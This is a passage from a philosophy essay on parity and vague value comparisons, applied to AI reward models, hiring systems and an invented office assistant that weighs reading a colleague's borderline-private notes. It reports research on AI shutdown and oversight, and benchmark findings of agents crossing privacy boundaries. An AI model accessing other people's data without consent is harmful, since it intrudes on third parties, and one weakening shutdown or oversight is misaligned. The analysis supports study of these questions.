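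In Schoenfield's example, you can pay for either 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme in a low-income school, and the two are on a par. You have to deliver the money in cash. One cause has its office to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. UNANIMITY requires you to go east, but LINK permits you to go either way.

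Schoenfield argues for LINK on the grounds that people care about value, and about expected value only as a guide to it. If you know that going east will not bring about anything better, your concern for value does not support a requirement to go east. Some people still feel that you should help the traveller. Schoenfield replies that going west might reveal bad character even if it is permissible.

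Schoenfield doubts that replacing parity with indeterminacy would help, because you would still be certain that neither outcome is determinately better, and so it is hard to see how you could be determinately required to go east. But as the table of thresholds shows, on the vagueness view you cannot be certain that neither outcome is *better*, because on every sharpening there is a real chance that going east has the better outcome. LINK therefore does not apply unless "greater value" means "definitely greater value". That reading leaves out the fact that, on every sharpening, the possible gain from going east is larger than the equally likely loss.

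### Competitive options

Bales and colleagues defend a similar rule for people with incomplete preferences. They call an option *competitive* if, in every state of the world, its consequences are no worse than those of any alternative. Under their rule, Competitiveness, choosing a competitive option is rationally permissible. The rule applies only when the choice does not affect how likely each state is. Without this limit, someone who heard an air-raid siren could argue that she will either die or survive, and that in either case she would prefer not to have sat in an uncomfortable shelter.

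Both boxes are competitive, so she may take either. Bales and colleagues present the rule as a natural extension of *dominance*, the principle that one should choose an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some.

They also answer another of Hare's arguments, that the pound is a reason to take the left box and there is no reason to take the right one instead. In their counterexample, a charity offers someone who has lost all her clothes a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, with a coin toss deciding which is which. The right box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, each box also contains a suit.

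| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | suit-shop voucher, suit and dollar | casual voucher and dollar |
| Left box | casual voucher and suit | suit-shop voucher |

She would much prefer the casual voucher and a suit to any outcome with the suit-shop voucher, so she should take the left box. But the chances of each voucher and of a suit are the same in both boxes, and only the right box has a dollar. If she counted these reasons separately, she would choose the wrong box. The example is a good objection to Hare's argument, but not to prospectism, which assigns values to whole outcomes and can recommend the left box here.

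Bales and colleagues also find it plausible that a person must choose a competitive option if some of her options are competitive and others are not. A case in Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) shows that this stronger rule has a serious problem. The case has three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + £1 | S | A |
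| 2 | A | A + £1 | S |
| 3 | S | A | A + £1 |

In state 1, gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 by a pound, and in the other two states neither is better, so the stronger rule requires choosing gamble 1 over gamble 2. Likewise, it requires gamble 2 over gamble 3, and gamble 3 over gamble 1. Yet all three gambles have the same prospect. Competitiveness itself avoids this cycle because it permits options but never requires them.

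### A reply from 2025

Francis and Gustafsson argue that, if incomplete preferences can be rational, a person should still prefer the sweetened gamble. Bader had also recommended stochastic dominance for outcomes that cannot be compared, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017).

They first deny that a person may always defer to her better-informed self. Suppose one gamble pays a pound if a coin lands heads and another pays a pound if it lands tails. She knows she will not be indifferent between them once she has seen the coin, but she should be indifferent now. Deference therefore has exceptions, and its defenders must explain why a lack of preference is not one of them.

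Francis and Gustafsson reinterpret Schoenfield's point that outcomes are what matter. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in poetry still has reasons for each, because law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. In the box case, the two gambles offer equal chances of fulfilment, and the sweetened one offers slightly more money. Each reason to prefer the sweetened gamble comes from a feature of an outcome. Schoenfield had accused rival theories of "an expected-value fetish", and Francis and Gustafsson reply that caring only about which outcome ranks higher overall is "an overall-ranking fetish". Their reply works if money and fulfilment contribute separately to how good a career is. The suit and the casual voucher did not contribute separately, so the argument does not cover every case.

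Their other argument does not depend on this assumption. It involves a terrible career, C, which is worse than A and S in every respect the person cares about, and four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | S | C |
| 2 | C | S | A |
| 3 | S | C | A |
| 4 | S | A | C |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which state gives A and which gives C. Since A and C are easy to compare and the states are equally likely, she should be indifferent between these gambles.
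2. For the same reason, she should be indifferent between gambles 2 and 3, which exchange C and S, and between gambles 3 and 4, which exchange C and A.
3. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
4. Those two gambles have the same result in state 3, so she can ignore it. She should then be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and S in state 2, and getting S in state 1 and A in state 2.

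Without the added pound, it would therefore make no difference to her which career was in which box. Swapping the contracts and then adding a pound makes the left box better than the right. Anyone who permits choosing the right box has to reject transitivity, indifference to swapping A and C, or the practice of ignoring states in which two gambles have the same result. Each of these is harder to give up than Competitiveness, so a defender of parity also has good reason to say she must choose the left box.

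### The argument in *Share the Sugar*

In *Share the Sugar* (also circulated as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a related case to argue that no two things are incomparable in value. They call two things incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other, so their argument also applies to parity. A *lottery* assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. The argument uses five principles.

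- *Negative Dominance.* If no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of a second, the first lottery is not better than the second.
- *Personal Good.* Suppose each person is equally likely to exist in both lotteries. If, for every person and every life, the first lottery gives that person at least as high a probability of a life at least as good as that one, the first lottery is at least as good overall. If the probability is also higher for some person and some life, the first lottery is better.
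- *Incomparability Transmission.* If two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable.
- *Small Improvements.* If an outcome is incomparable with two others, some change that makes it better or worse for one person, and leaves it equally good for everyone else, keeps it incomparable with both.
- *Richness.* Any assignment of lives to a finite group of people is a possible outcome, and any assignment of probabilities to finitely many outcomes is a lottery.

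Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a fair coin decides which lives Kim and Lee have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Kim artist, Lee banker | Kim banker, Lee artist |
| Lottery 2 | Kim slightly better-off artist, Lee artist | both bankers |

1. By Incomparability Transmission, an outcome in which both are artists, or both are bankers, is incomparable with each outcome of lottery 1.
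2. By Small Improvements, Kim's life as an artist can be slightly better without changing this. (If only a slight worsening is possible, a similar argument works.)
3. So no outcome of lottery 2 is at least as good as any outcome of lottery 1. By Negative Dominance, lottery 2 is not better.
4. Lee has the same chances in both lotteries, while Kim's chances are better in lottery 2. By Personal Good, lottery 2 is better, which contradicts step 3.

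Negative Dominance is weaker than the reasoning by outcomes in Hare's case, because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other. It is consistent with taking the left box, because the left box might contain A plus a pound, which is better than the A that the right box might contain. Someone who takes the left box can therefore accept Negative Dominance, and then has to answer this argument.

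### Whether the argument affects soft incommensurateness

The argument does not refute the vagueness view. On any sharpening where the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, the heads outcome of lottery 2 is better than both outcomes of lottery 1. On any sharpening where the banker's life is better, the tails outcome of lottery 2 is better than both. So it is definite that *some* outcome of lottery 2 is better than both outcomes of lottery 1, but not which one.

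Tarsney and colleagues recognise this and suggest that people who explain incomparability as indeterminacy replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle: one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Without gaps, a defender of vagueness can also keep the original principle, as long as "at least as good" does not mean "definitely at least as good". On every acceptable completion, some outcome of lottery 2 is at least as good as some outcome of lottery 1, so the principle never implies that lottery 2 is not better.

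Francis and Gustafsson's example of a job offer shows why the version with "definitely" is implausible. The plain package pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative gives an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Suppose it is vague whether a day of holiday is worth $1,000, $4,000 or something in between. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

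| Value of a day | Plain package | Long holiday | High salary | Average of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 155 | 205 | 180 |
| 2 | 230 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 4 | 300 | 320 | 220 | 270 |

The plain package is not definitely better than either possible result of the gamble, but it is definitely better than the gamble.

People who believe in hard incommensurateness cannot answer in the same way, because they think that definitely no outcome of lottery 2 is at least as good as any outcome of lottery 1. They have to give up one of the principles. Tarsney and colleagues think Negative Dominance is the natural one to reject, and the job offer supports this if the packages are on a par. Rejecting it would also rule out Schoenfield's permission to drive west, since the principle behind that permission implies Negative Dominance. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and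 Negative Dominance*, instead explores keeping Negative Dominance and incomplete preferences while giving up Independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is preferable.

The argument also applies to the neutral range in population ethics, with not existing in place of the banker's life and a life that makes the world neither better nor worse in place of the artist's. Kim and Lee each have a 50% chance of existing in both lotteries, so Personal Good still applies. Rabinowicz must therefore give up one of the principles to defend a definitely neutral range, while Broome can treat the whole range as vague.

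Personal Good and Negative Dominance might not both be true even if everything is comparable. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries over groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on people, in which chance decides how many of the groups exist. In the first lottery, everyone in the largest existing group has a bad life, worth −1, and everyone else has a good life, worth +1. The probabilities give each person a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but the bad lives always outnumber the good by one, so the total is always −1. The second lottery swaps the good and bad lives, so each person's chance of a good life falls to one third, but the total is always +1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but if the total determines which outcome is better, Negative Dominance implies that it is not.

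## How AI systems handle comparisons with no determinate answer

A person who compares the secure career at 70,000 with career A can conclude that neither is definitely better. Many AI systems cannot reach this conclusion because they give each option a single number and rank the options by it. They therefore always rank one option above the other or rank the two as equally good.

### One score for every option

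In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car's planning software scores each possible path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, but nobody claims that these weights are morally correct.

A similar program could compare careers. Suppose it gives the secure career one point for every 1,000 of pay and gives A a total of 71 points. A then beats the secure career at 70,000 and loses to it at 72,000. In effect, the program uses only one sharpening of "better than", the one with a threshold of 71,000. Any pay rise would break a tie, so the program never treats two options as incommensurate.

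Other systems keep the objectives separate. *Pareto optimisation* lists every option that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Wang describes a project that simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers and left policymakers to choose from such a list.

But two options on the list need not be incommensurate. They may be exactly equally good, or one may be obviously better. In Wang's extreme example, the options are preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both are on the list because only the second includes cake.

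### What forced choices hide

Developers of language models cannot easily write down weights for everything that makes an answer good, so they usually derive a score from people's choices. The model produces two answers to a question and a person picks one. Developers use many such picks to train a *reward model* that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

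A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If two options have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person picks the first is

P(first) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap brings it closer to 0% or 100%.

Suppose someone must choose between careers many times and cannot say she is undecided. Apart from occasional slips, she picks the secure career at 72,000 over the same career at 70,000. When A is an option, she picks at random. No set of scores fits these choices, because if A and the secure career at 70,000 have equal scores, the secure career at 72,000 should beat both equally often. With the same number of choices for each pair, the scores that make her choices most likely give the following result.

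| Comparison | Her choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Secure career at 72,000 over the same career at 70,000 | 95% | 79% |
| Secure career at 72,000 over A | 50% | 66% |
| A over the secure career at 70,000 | 50% | 66% |

The fitted model ranks A between the two salaries, although she has no such ranking. It also underestimates how sure she is that more pay is better.

Even a single choice is ambiguous. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after thinking hard. Wang points out that the recorded choice is the same in each case.

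Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two states that a forced choice conceals. A person is in *conflict* if strong priorities pull her in opposite directions, as when she can save either her mother or 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley. She is *indifferent* if nothing she cares about is at stake, as when she can save either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Bradley–Terry and similar models treat both states as noise. In simulations, a learning program needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they were undecided, even if they didn't say which kind of indecision it was.

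In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) forced seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, potential crash victims, city populations and radioactive half-lives. The models' choices often formed cycles that no single noisy ranking could explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did. For the crash victims, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

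A mixture of rankings may come from ignorance, so it is not good evidence that the options are incommensurate, even though the rankings look like the sharpenings of a vague comparative. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B had an effective number of 4.48 rankings for half-lives, where every question has a correct answer.

### The argument that safety requires incomplete preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that forced choices can also weaken human control. They study a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or let the person decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off.

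The robot provably always stays under supervision if the person is rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants. A robot that is too sure of what the person wants has less reason to defer to someone who seems unreliable.

Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot in their setup, which models her preferences, will then treat her as less than fully rational, even though she has made no mistake. They conclude that its model must allow for *incomplete* preferences, meaning that she may neither prefer one option to the other nor be indifferent between them.

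This is a good reason not to treat every reversal as an error. The reason doesn't depend on parity, because a person who finds a comparison vague may also choose differently on different days. For shutting down, though, Benavoli and colleagues recommend against leaving the comparison open. They say an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks can outweigh it. "Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to this kind of priority.

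### Wang's two problems

Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equal, and leaves open whether vagueness could explain such cases. Wang argues that AI agents that work by optimising face an *identification problem* because they cannot recognise these cases. Even if they could, they would face a *resolution problem*, because they could not come to prefer one option through deliberation.

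According to Wang, the identification problem makes it harder to align AI with human values in three ways:

- *Blockage.* There may be no single correct set of weights for values such as efficiency and fairness. Experts could agree on this completely, and a system with one fixed set of weights would still treat as easy some choices that they all consider hard.
- *Untrustworthiness.* If Sartre's student had felt no difficulty in choosing between his mother and the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him. People may be similarly suspicious of a machine that never finds a choice hard.
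- *Unreliability.* A system that learns from choices cannot tell which of them express a preference.

The worry about trust is the weakest, since people have long used ordinary software for which no choice is hard. Wang accepts this, but replies that AI agents have more general tasks and less supervision. Blockage is more serious because better information and wider agreement would not remove it. But a system that picks one of two incommensurate options has not definitely chosen badly. It does more harm if it tells people that its pick is better, or makes the same arbitrary choice for millions of people.

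Wang proposes an *ensemble* of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The system prefers an option if all the models favour it, and reports a hard choice if they disagree. In Elson's two-holiday example, Churchill wins under one weight for price and Florida wins under the other, so the system would report a hard choice. It would recommend the more exciting version of Churchill, which wins under both weights.

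Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it. Someone would still have to decide which weights are acceptable, and any fixed set of weights draws a sharp boundary between hard and easy choices. The ensemble also cannot show why a choice is hard, because the weights, like the switching points for the two careers, could be different ways of making a vague word precise or different permissible preferences.

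The resolution problem depends on a demanding standard for resolving a choice. A person can reconsider her goals until she prefers one option, and Wang knows of no AI system that can similarly revise its own goals. Giving systems this ability might make their goals less predictable and harder to interpret. It might also let them make trade-offs that people should make themselves. But some choices come too fast for a person to make and seem too important to settle by a coin toss. Wang does not say whether such systems should be built.

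If Elson is right that a person may choose arbitrarily in these cases, an AI system could pick an option at random. It would need to keep a record of its picks, though, because a series of them could otherwise leave its user with something worse than she could have had.

### Whether the argument covers language models

Wang doubts that the argument about optimisers applies directly to language models. When someone asks one to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, it predicts text rather than scoring the two holidays. Wang describes this as playing the role of a decision-maker.

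The argument also does not carry over for a simpler reason. Training raises the scores of a model's *answers*, which are distinct from the options they describe. "Neither career is definitely better" is an answer too, and developers could reward it. So even if every answer has a single score, the model does not have to rank the careers. The same is true of any optimiser that can hand a choice to a person, provided its designers also score that action.

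Wang accepts that developers could in principle train a model to label hard choices as people do. In practice, few people reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, so good labels would be scarce. The model's own probabilities can't replace those labels, because it may give two answers equal probability when the options are equally good, when they are incommensurate, or when it lacks information.

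Language models therefore have to be tested to see whether they recognise such cases. The Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it* describes how Harvard researchers gave moral dilemmas to versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. Some were tragic trade-offs, in which each option sacrifices something morally important. The models called these difficult, yet in nearly 87% of trials all four chose the same option, usually the one that protected workers' safety. In earlier research, people who were truly undecided chose roughly at random.

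The researchers see this as a sign of a hidden ranking of values. Consistency is not a fault in itself, since someone who always favours the same value is less likely to end up worse off after a series of choices. But a user who asks several models for advice may take their agreement as evidence that the other option is worse.

### Experiments on undetermined preferences

In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang reported in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* how GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model OSS-120B answered questions about a person's preferences. The prompts contained enough information to settle only some of the questions.

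Some of the questions compared bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, tacos third and burgers fourth. Pizza and tacos are then better than sushi and burgers, because pizza ranks above sushi and tacos rank above burgers. But the ranking does not settle whether pizza and burgers are better than sushi and tacos. That depends on how much more the person likes pizza than sushi, and tacos than burgers.

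Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B 60 undetermined comparisons of bundles and 60 matched determined ones. They presented the rankings as lists of symbols, as plain sentences and as a story about someone choosing a meal. They also asked about items missing from the ranking. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each presentation.

| Type of question | Correct answer | GPT-5.2 | OSS-120B |
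|---|---|---|---|
| Determined bundles | the better bundle | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Undetermined bundles | undecided | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Item missing from the ranking | undecided | 48, 50, 42 | 50, 53, 33 |

The models almost always chose the bundle that contained the person's favourite item, even when the favourite was alone and the other bundle had 20 items. In free-form tests of all four models, at most 20% of answers correctly left an undetermined comparison open, even when the prompt allowed the answer "Can't decide". Few answers presented the favourite-item rule as an assumption. When the models could write code, they built a similar assumption into the program and got every undetermined comparison of bundles wrong.

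The models did better with some other forms of indeterminacy. In one test, they had to use a list of preferences between pairs of items to determine whether a chain of preferences connected two other items. When there was no chain, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B recognised its absence at least 97% of the time, Gemini between 50% and 80%, and Claude at most 13%. All four models reached 100% when they had a multiple-choice option for insufficient information.

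Some of this success came from models answering "insufficient information" too readily. On the densest lists, GPT-5.2 found a nine-step chain only 17% of the time when one existed. Claude always found it in the free-form version, but its score fell to 33% when "insufficient information" was an option. A model can do well on undetermined questions by overusing that answer, so a fair test also needs determined questions.

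Another test comes closer to vagueness. Models had to judge whether an item was in a person's top five when it tied with another item for fifth place. No information about the person's preferences was missing, but the term "top five" includes no rule for breaking the tie. When "uncertain" was an available answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time, Claude 40%, OSS-120B 30% and Gemini never.

The questions about bundles, by contrast, test whether models recognise ignorance. The person may definitely prefer one of the bundles even though her ranking of single items does not reveal which. The prompt blurred the difference between an unknown preference and no preference by telling models to answer "Can't decide" if there was "no preference". The results show models filling a gap with an unstated rule. They therefore do not show how models would compare two careers that are incommensurate even when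 all the facts are known, although a model that filled the gap in the same way there would hide the incommensurateness. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, to which the percentages may not apply.

### Chang's Parity Framework

Chang thinks AI systems need a different basic design because the usual one assumes the trichotomy. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang 2025) proposes a "Parity Framework" with three main features.

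One of Chang's proposals is that systems should take values as inputs. Amazon once built a recruitment program that was meant to find the best candidates but looked for people similar to past hires. Most of those were men, so the program marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. Chang would have the program process judgements such as "Arun is productive" instead of a stand-in for merit. But she allows a system to infer such judgements from evidence like social media posts, so an unreliable stand-in could still distort the result at an earlier stage.

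Chang also recommends narrow algorithms, each for a group of choices in which the same values matter. A good factory manager needs different qualities from a good philosophy professor, so hiring for the two jobs requires different algorithms.

The third feature is human input in hard choices. The system can choose either option, toss a coin, or report that the choice is hard. Suppose a hiring program finds that Arun is more productive, that Bing is more creative and works better in a team, and that the two are on a par overall. It passes the choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program increases the weight on productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee drifts into choosing Arun without making a commitment, the program records the choice but still treats similar cases as hard.

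Chang insists that the committee must actually make the commitment, because on her view the commitment itself makes Arun the better candidate. Even a program that could predict the commitment perfectly should therefore not change the weights beforehand.

Work on this design is at an early stage. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes that uses simplified "toy" models. The team is working on recruitment and on a prototype app that helps people with personal hard choices, but the Faculty reports no test results. The philosopher Kit Fine is developing the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options without giving each option its own value.

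Waiting for people to decide also takes time. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to a person would be useless and could be dangerous. Chang accepts that her design would be too slow for some purposes, and thinks that the more hard choices an area contains, the less suitable it is for AI.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, Chang faced the objection that a system without parity would go wrong only in hard cases. She compared such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Their choices may not be bad, but the child gives up the chance to shape her own life. This is a strong reason to leave personal choices to the person concerned, and it applies equally if the options are incomparable or the comparison is vague. It is less clear that this reason applies to a hospital that has to allocate a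 liver.

### Telling parity from vagueness and ignorance

Chang holds in *Human in the Loop!* that when a machine faces uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, the relation between the options always permits it to toss a coin. The machine may never do so when the options are on a par. To follow this rule, it would first have to know which kind of case it was facing.

An AI system could not use any of the methods above to tell which of these cases it faces, because in each of them a small improvement can seem not to settle the comparison, and an ensemble may disagree. *Parity versus Ignorance* lists the same four explanations of hard choices and defends the ignorance explanation, so philosophers have not agreed on how to classify the standard examples. A system could apply Chang's stipulation test only by relying on people's judgements about particular cases, and those judgements are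 in dispute.

The rule is also doubtful in cases of uncertainty, because a coin toss is a poor way to decide if the evidence favours one option or more evidence is easy to get.

Chang gives a partial answer in the 2025 paper, where she allows that a system with four possible outputs could still be necessary for alignment if hard choices turned out to be cases of ignorance or indeterminacy. Its designers could have it report every comparison that stays open, whatever the reason, and let people decide what to do. The system would not have to classify these comparisons, but people would have to deal with more of them. The design would also not depend on Chang's theory of value, since Broome could regard the committee's new weight on productivity as a choice of sharpening.

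The theories still differ over whether the machine may settle an open comparison by itself. Elson's view allows it to pick arbitrarily, while Chang holds that only a person's commitment can make one option better. But Chang also allows people to drift into an option for reasons that already count in its favour. A machine could be built to choose for such reasons, so parity alone does not explain why it must wait for a person to decide.

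## A borderline intrusion weighed against its benefit

In work on AI agents, a *boundary* separates what one party controls from everything outside it. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) gives skin, a fence around a yard and a network firewall as examples, and describes asking permission as the accepted way to enter someone's personal space. Engineers often use the word for limits on the agent itself. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), these limits determine which tools, files and networks the agent can access. A *boundary-crossing action* accesses or changes something another party controls, such as data or property, without that party's consent. An agent can do this without exceeding its own access rights.

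### Notes in a shared folder

This invented case applies the views on vague value. An AI office assistant works for Nina and needs some figures that her colleague Omar has written down. Omar's notes are in a folder that the whole team can open, but he wrote them for himself and has never said whether others may read them. It is borderline whether the notes are private. If the assistant reads them, Nina saves a few minutes; otherwise, she will get the figures from Omar later.

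It is vague whether reading the notes is an intrusion, because that depends on whether they are private. It is also vague how many of Nina's minutes would outweigh an intrusion. Suppose that any figure from 20 to 40 is acceptable. The range is wide because the loss is Omar's and the gain is Nina's, and there is no exact rate for weighing one against the other. Suppose also that reading the notes involves no loss if they are not private.

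Each sharpening has to settle both matters. For a given sharpening, let *x* be how bad it is to read the notes, measured in minutes saved. Then *x* is 0 if the notes are not private and between 20 and 40 if they are. The value of reading minus the value of waiting is the number of minutes saved minus *x*.

| Minutes saved | Not private | Private, intrusion costs 20 | Private, intrusion costs 40 | Result |
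|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +45 | +25 | +5 | reading is definitely better |
| 30 | +30 | +10 | −10 | indeterminate |
| 5 | +5 | −15 | −35 | indeterminate |
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −40 | reading is definitely not better |

If reading saves 45 minutes, it is better on every sharpening, even though it is still borderline whether it intrudes on Omar. A comparison can therefore have a definite answer even when one of the factors it depends on is borderline. The vagueness of "private" affects the ranking only if the saving is small enough for Omar's privacy to change which option is better.

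The comparison is indeterminate at both 30 minutes and 5, but for different reasons. At 5 minutes, the answer depends only on whether the notes are private. Reading is better if they are not, and waiting is better if they are, no matter how bad an intrusion is. A company rule that defined "private" precisely would therefore settle the comparison. At 30 minutes, the same rule would settle it only if it classed the notes as not private. If the rule classed them as private, it would still be vague whether 30 minutes outweighs the intrusion.

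The assistant could also ask Omar. Suppose this takes five of Nina's minutes and Omar will agree. Reading with permission is not an intrusion on any sharpening, so if the notes would save 45 minutes, asking first gives a net saving of 40 with no loss to Omar. Asking is therefore definitely better than waiting. Compared with reading at once, asking is worse by 5 if the notes are not private and better by at least 15 if they are. So although reading at once is definitely better than waiting, it is not definitely the best option if the assistant can ask.

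### When reading saves nothing

Suppose the figures are also in Nina's own email, so reading Omar's notes would save no time. Reading is then definitely not better than waiting, and it is borderline whether waiting is better. The collapsing principle implies that waiting is definitely better. This is wrong, because if the notes are not private, reading them does no harm and saves no time, so the two options are equally good. The weak collapsing principle correctly implies only that waiting is definitely either better or equally good.

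The case has the same form as Elson's counterexample about the traveller, with "private" in place of "large". Suppose the assistant could also read Omar's diary, which is definitely private, and that doing so would again save nothing and be exactly as bad as any other intrusion. The principle would then imply both that the notes are definitely private and that they are definitely not.

Broome called the traveller example contrived, but ordinary rules about private documents can have the same feature. Many offices forbid people to open confidential files but don't rank those files by how confidential they are.

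Someone could defend the collapsing principle by denying that the harm of reading the notes is all or nothing. If reading borderline private notes were slightly bad in itself, even only as bad as losing one minute, waiting would be definitely better when reading saves no time. Gustafsson made a similar suggestion about countries that are borderline large. It is more plausible here, because Omar might be slightly annoyed to learn that someone had read his borderline private notes. But his annoyance is a separate harm. If he never finds out, he won't be annoyed, and the two options are again equally good if the notes are not private.

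### Declining at 30 and reading at 25

Now suppose the assistant waits when reading a set of notes would save Nina 30 minutes. A week later it reads a similar set that would save her 25 minutes. The two sets are so alike that, on every sharpening, either both are private or neither is, and intruding on one would be as bad as intruding on the other.

The assistant's two choices have a total value of 25 − *x*. If it had read the first set of notes and left the second alone, the total would have been 30 − *x*, which is better by 5 on every sharpening. Either way the assistant reads one set of borderline notes, but reading the first set would have saved Nina five more minutes. This is a case of normative leakage, like the one with the two careers.

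Current agents behave inconsistently when they repeat a task. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 110 ordinary office requests in simulated workplaces, five times each. Each request left room for a harmful action, such as revealing a colleague's resignation in a shared calendar invitation. DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided harmful actions in at least one attempt on 51.8% of the tasks, but in all five on only 9.1%, so on more than 40% of the tasks it respected the boundary in some attempts and crossed it in others. GPT-6 Astra, the most reliable of the four, avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks. These figures mostly concern boundaries clearer than Omar's, since the reviewers discussed ambiguous tasks and then kept, revised or dropped them.

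#### Broome's verdict

If betterness fully determines what the assistant ought to do, each choice is wrong on the sharpenings where the other option was better.

| Sharpening | Waiting when reading would save 30 | Reading to save 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Not private | wrong | permissible |
| Private, intrusion costs 22 | wrong | permissible |
| Private, intrusion costs 28 | wrong | wrong |
| Private, intrusion costs 35 | permissible | wrong |

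On every sharpening, at least one of the two choices is wrong, but neither is wrong on all of them. On Broome's view, the assistant has definitely made a mistake, though it is indeterminate which choice was wrong.

The same reasoning shows a mistake in a pattern that looks sensible. Suppose the assistant waits when reading the notes would save 5 minutes and reads them when it would save 15. If the notes are not private, it should have read them the first time. If they are private, it should not have read them the second time, because an intrusion is at least as bad as losing 20 minutes. So it has definitely made a mistake, but this time no other pattern is definitely better. The reverse pattern is worse by 10 minutes, and whether reading both times or waiting both times would be better depends on whether the notes are private.

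This can happen because the weight of the intrusion is either 0 or at least 20. If it could also be 10, there would be a sharpening on which both choices were right. The thresholds in the career example had no such gap, so a definite mistake there also meant a definite loss. A defender of Broome can fairly reply that the assistant was hedging between two answers about Omar's privacy, and that one of its two choices is wrong on either answer. But then a definite mistake does not always leave someone definitely worse off than under some other pattern of choices. The objection to waiting at 30 and reading at 25 is stronger, because Nina loses five minutes and Omar gains nothing.

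#### Chang's verdict

Suppose the notes are private and saving either 25 or 30 minutes is on a par with avoiding an intrusion. On Chang's later view, someone may drift into waiting on the first occasion and reading on the second without making a mistake, even though they lose five minutes, unless a commitment has made one of the options better.

The vagueness of "private" complicates Chang's view. Her rule for machines allows a coin toss when a concept is vague, but never between options on a par. How many minutes outweigh an intrusion looks like a question about parity. Whether the notes are private looks like an ordinary vague question, and it is the only question that matters when the saving is 5 minutes. Her rule therefore seems to let the assistant toss a coin to decide whether Omar's notes are private.

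Omar could reasonably object, since an arbitrary choice is harder to justify when the harm falls on someone else. Chang might answer that "private" is partly a word about value, so a coin toss cannot settle whether it applies. But many vague words an office assistant has to interpret, such as "confidential", "appropriate" and "urgent", are also partly about value. If the rule does not cover them, it is little help to the assistant.

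As in the careers example, Chang too must reject a plan made in advance to wait at 30 and read at 25, because it is definitely worse than a plan to wait at 25 and read at 30. Developers and employers often set an assistant's policy before any particular case arises. Chang and Broome still disagree if the assistant judges each case afresh and nobody planned the result.

A simple way to prevent the loss is to choose one figure, such as 35 minutes, and have the assistant read only if the saving is larger. It will then never wait in one case and read in a similar case where the saving is smaller. The figure is arbitrary, but it only has to stay the same.

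### Who would be making the commitment

Chang would say that a fixed figure is not a commitment. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang denies that committing to something consists in having an intention, a plan or a policy. An assistant that stores the rule about 35 minutes has a policy, but storing the rule has not made waiting any better.

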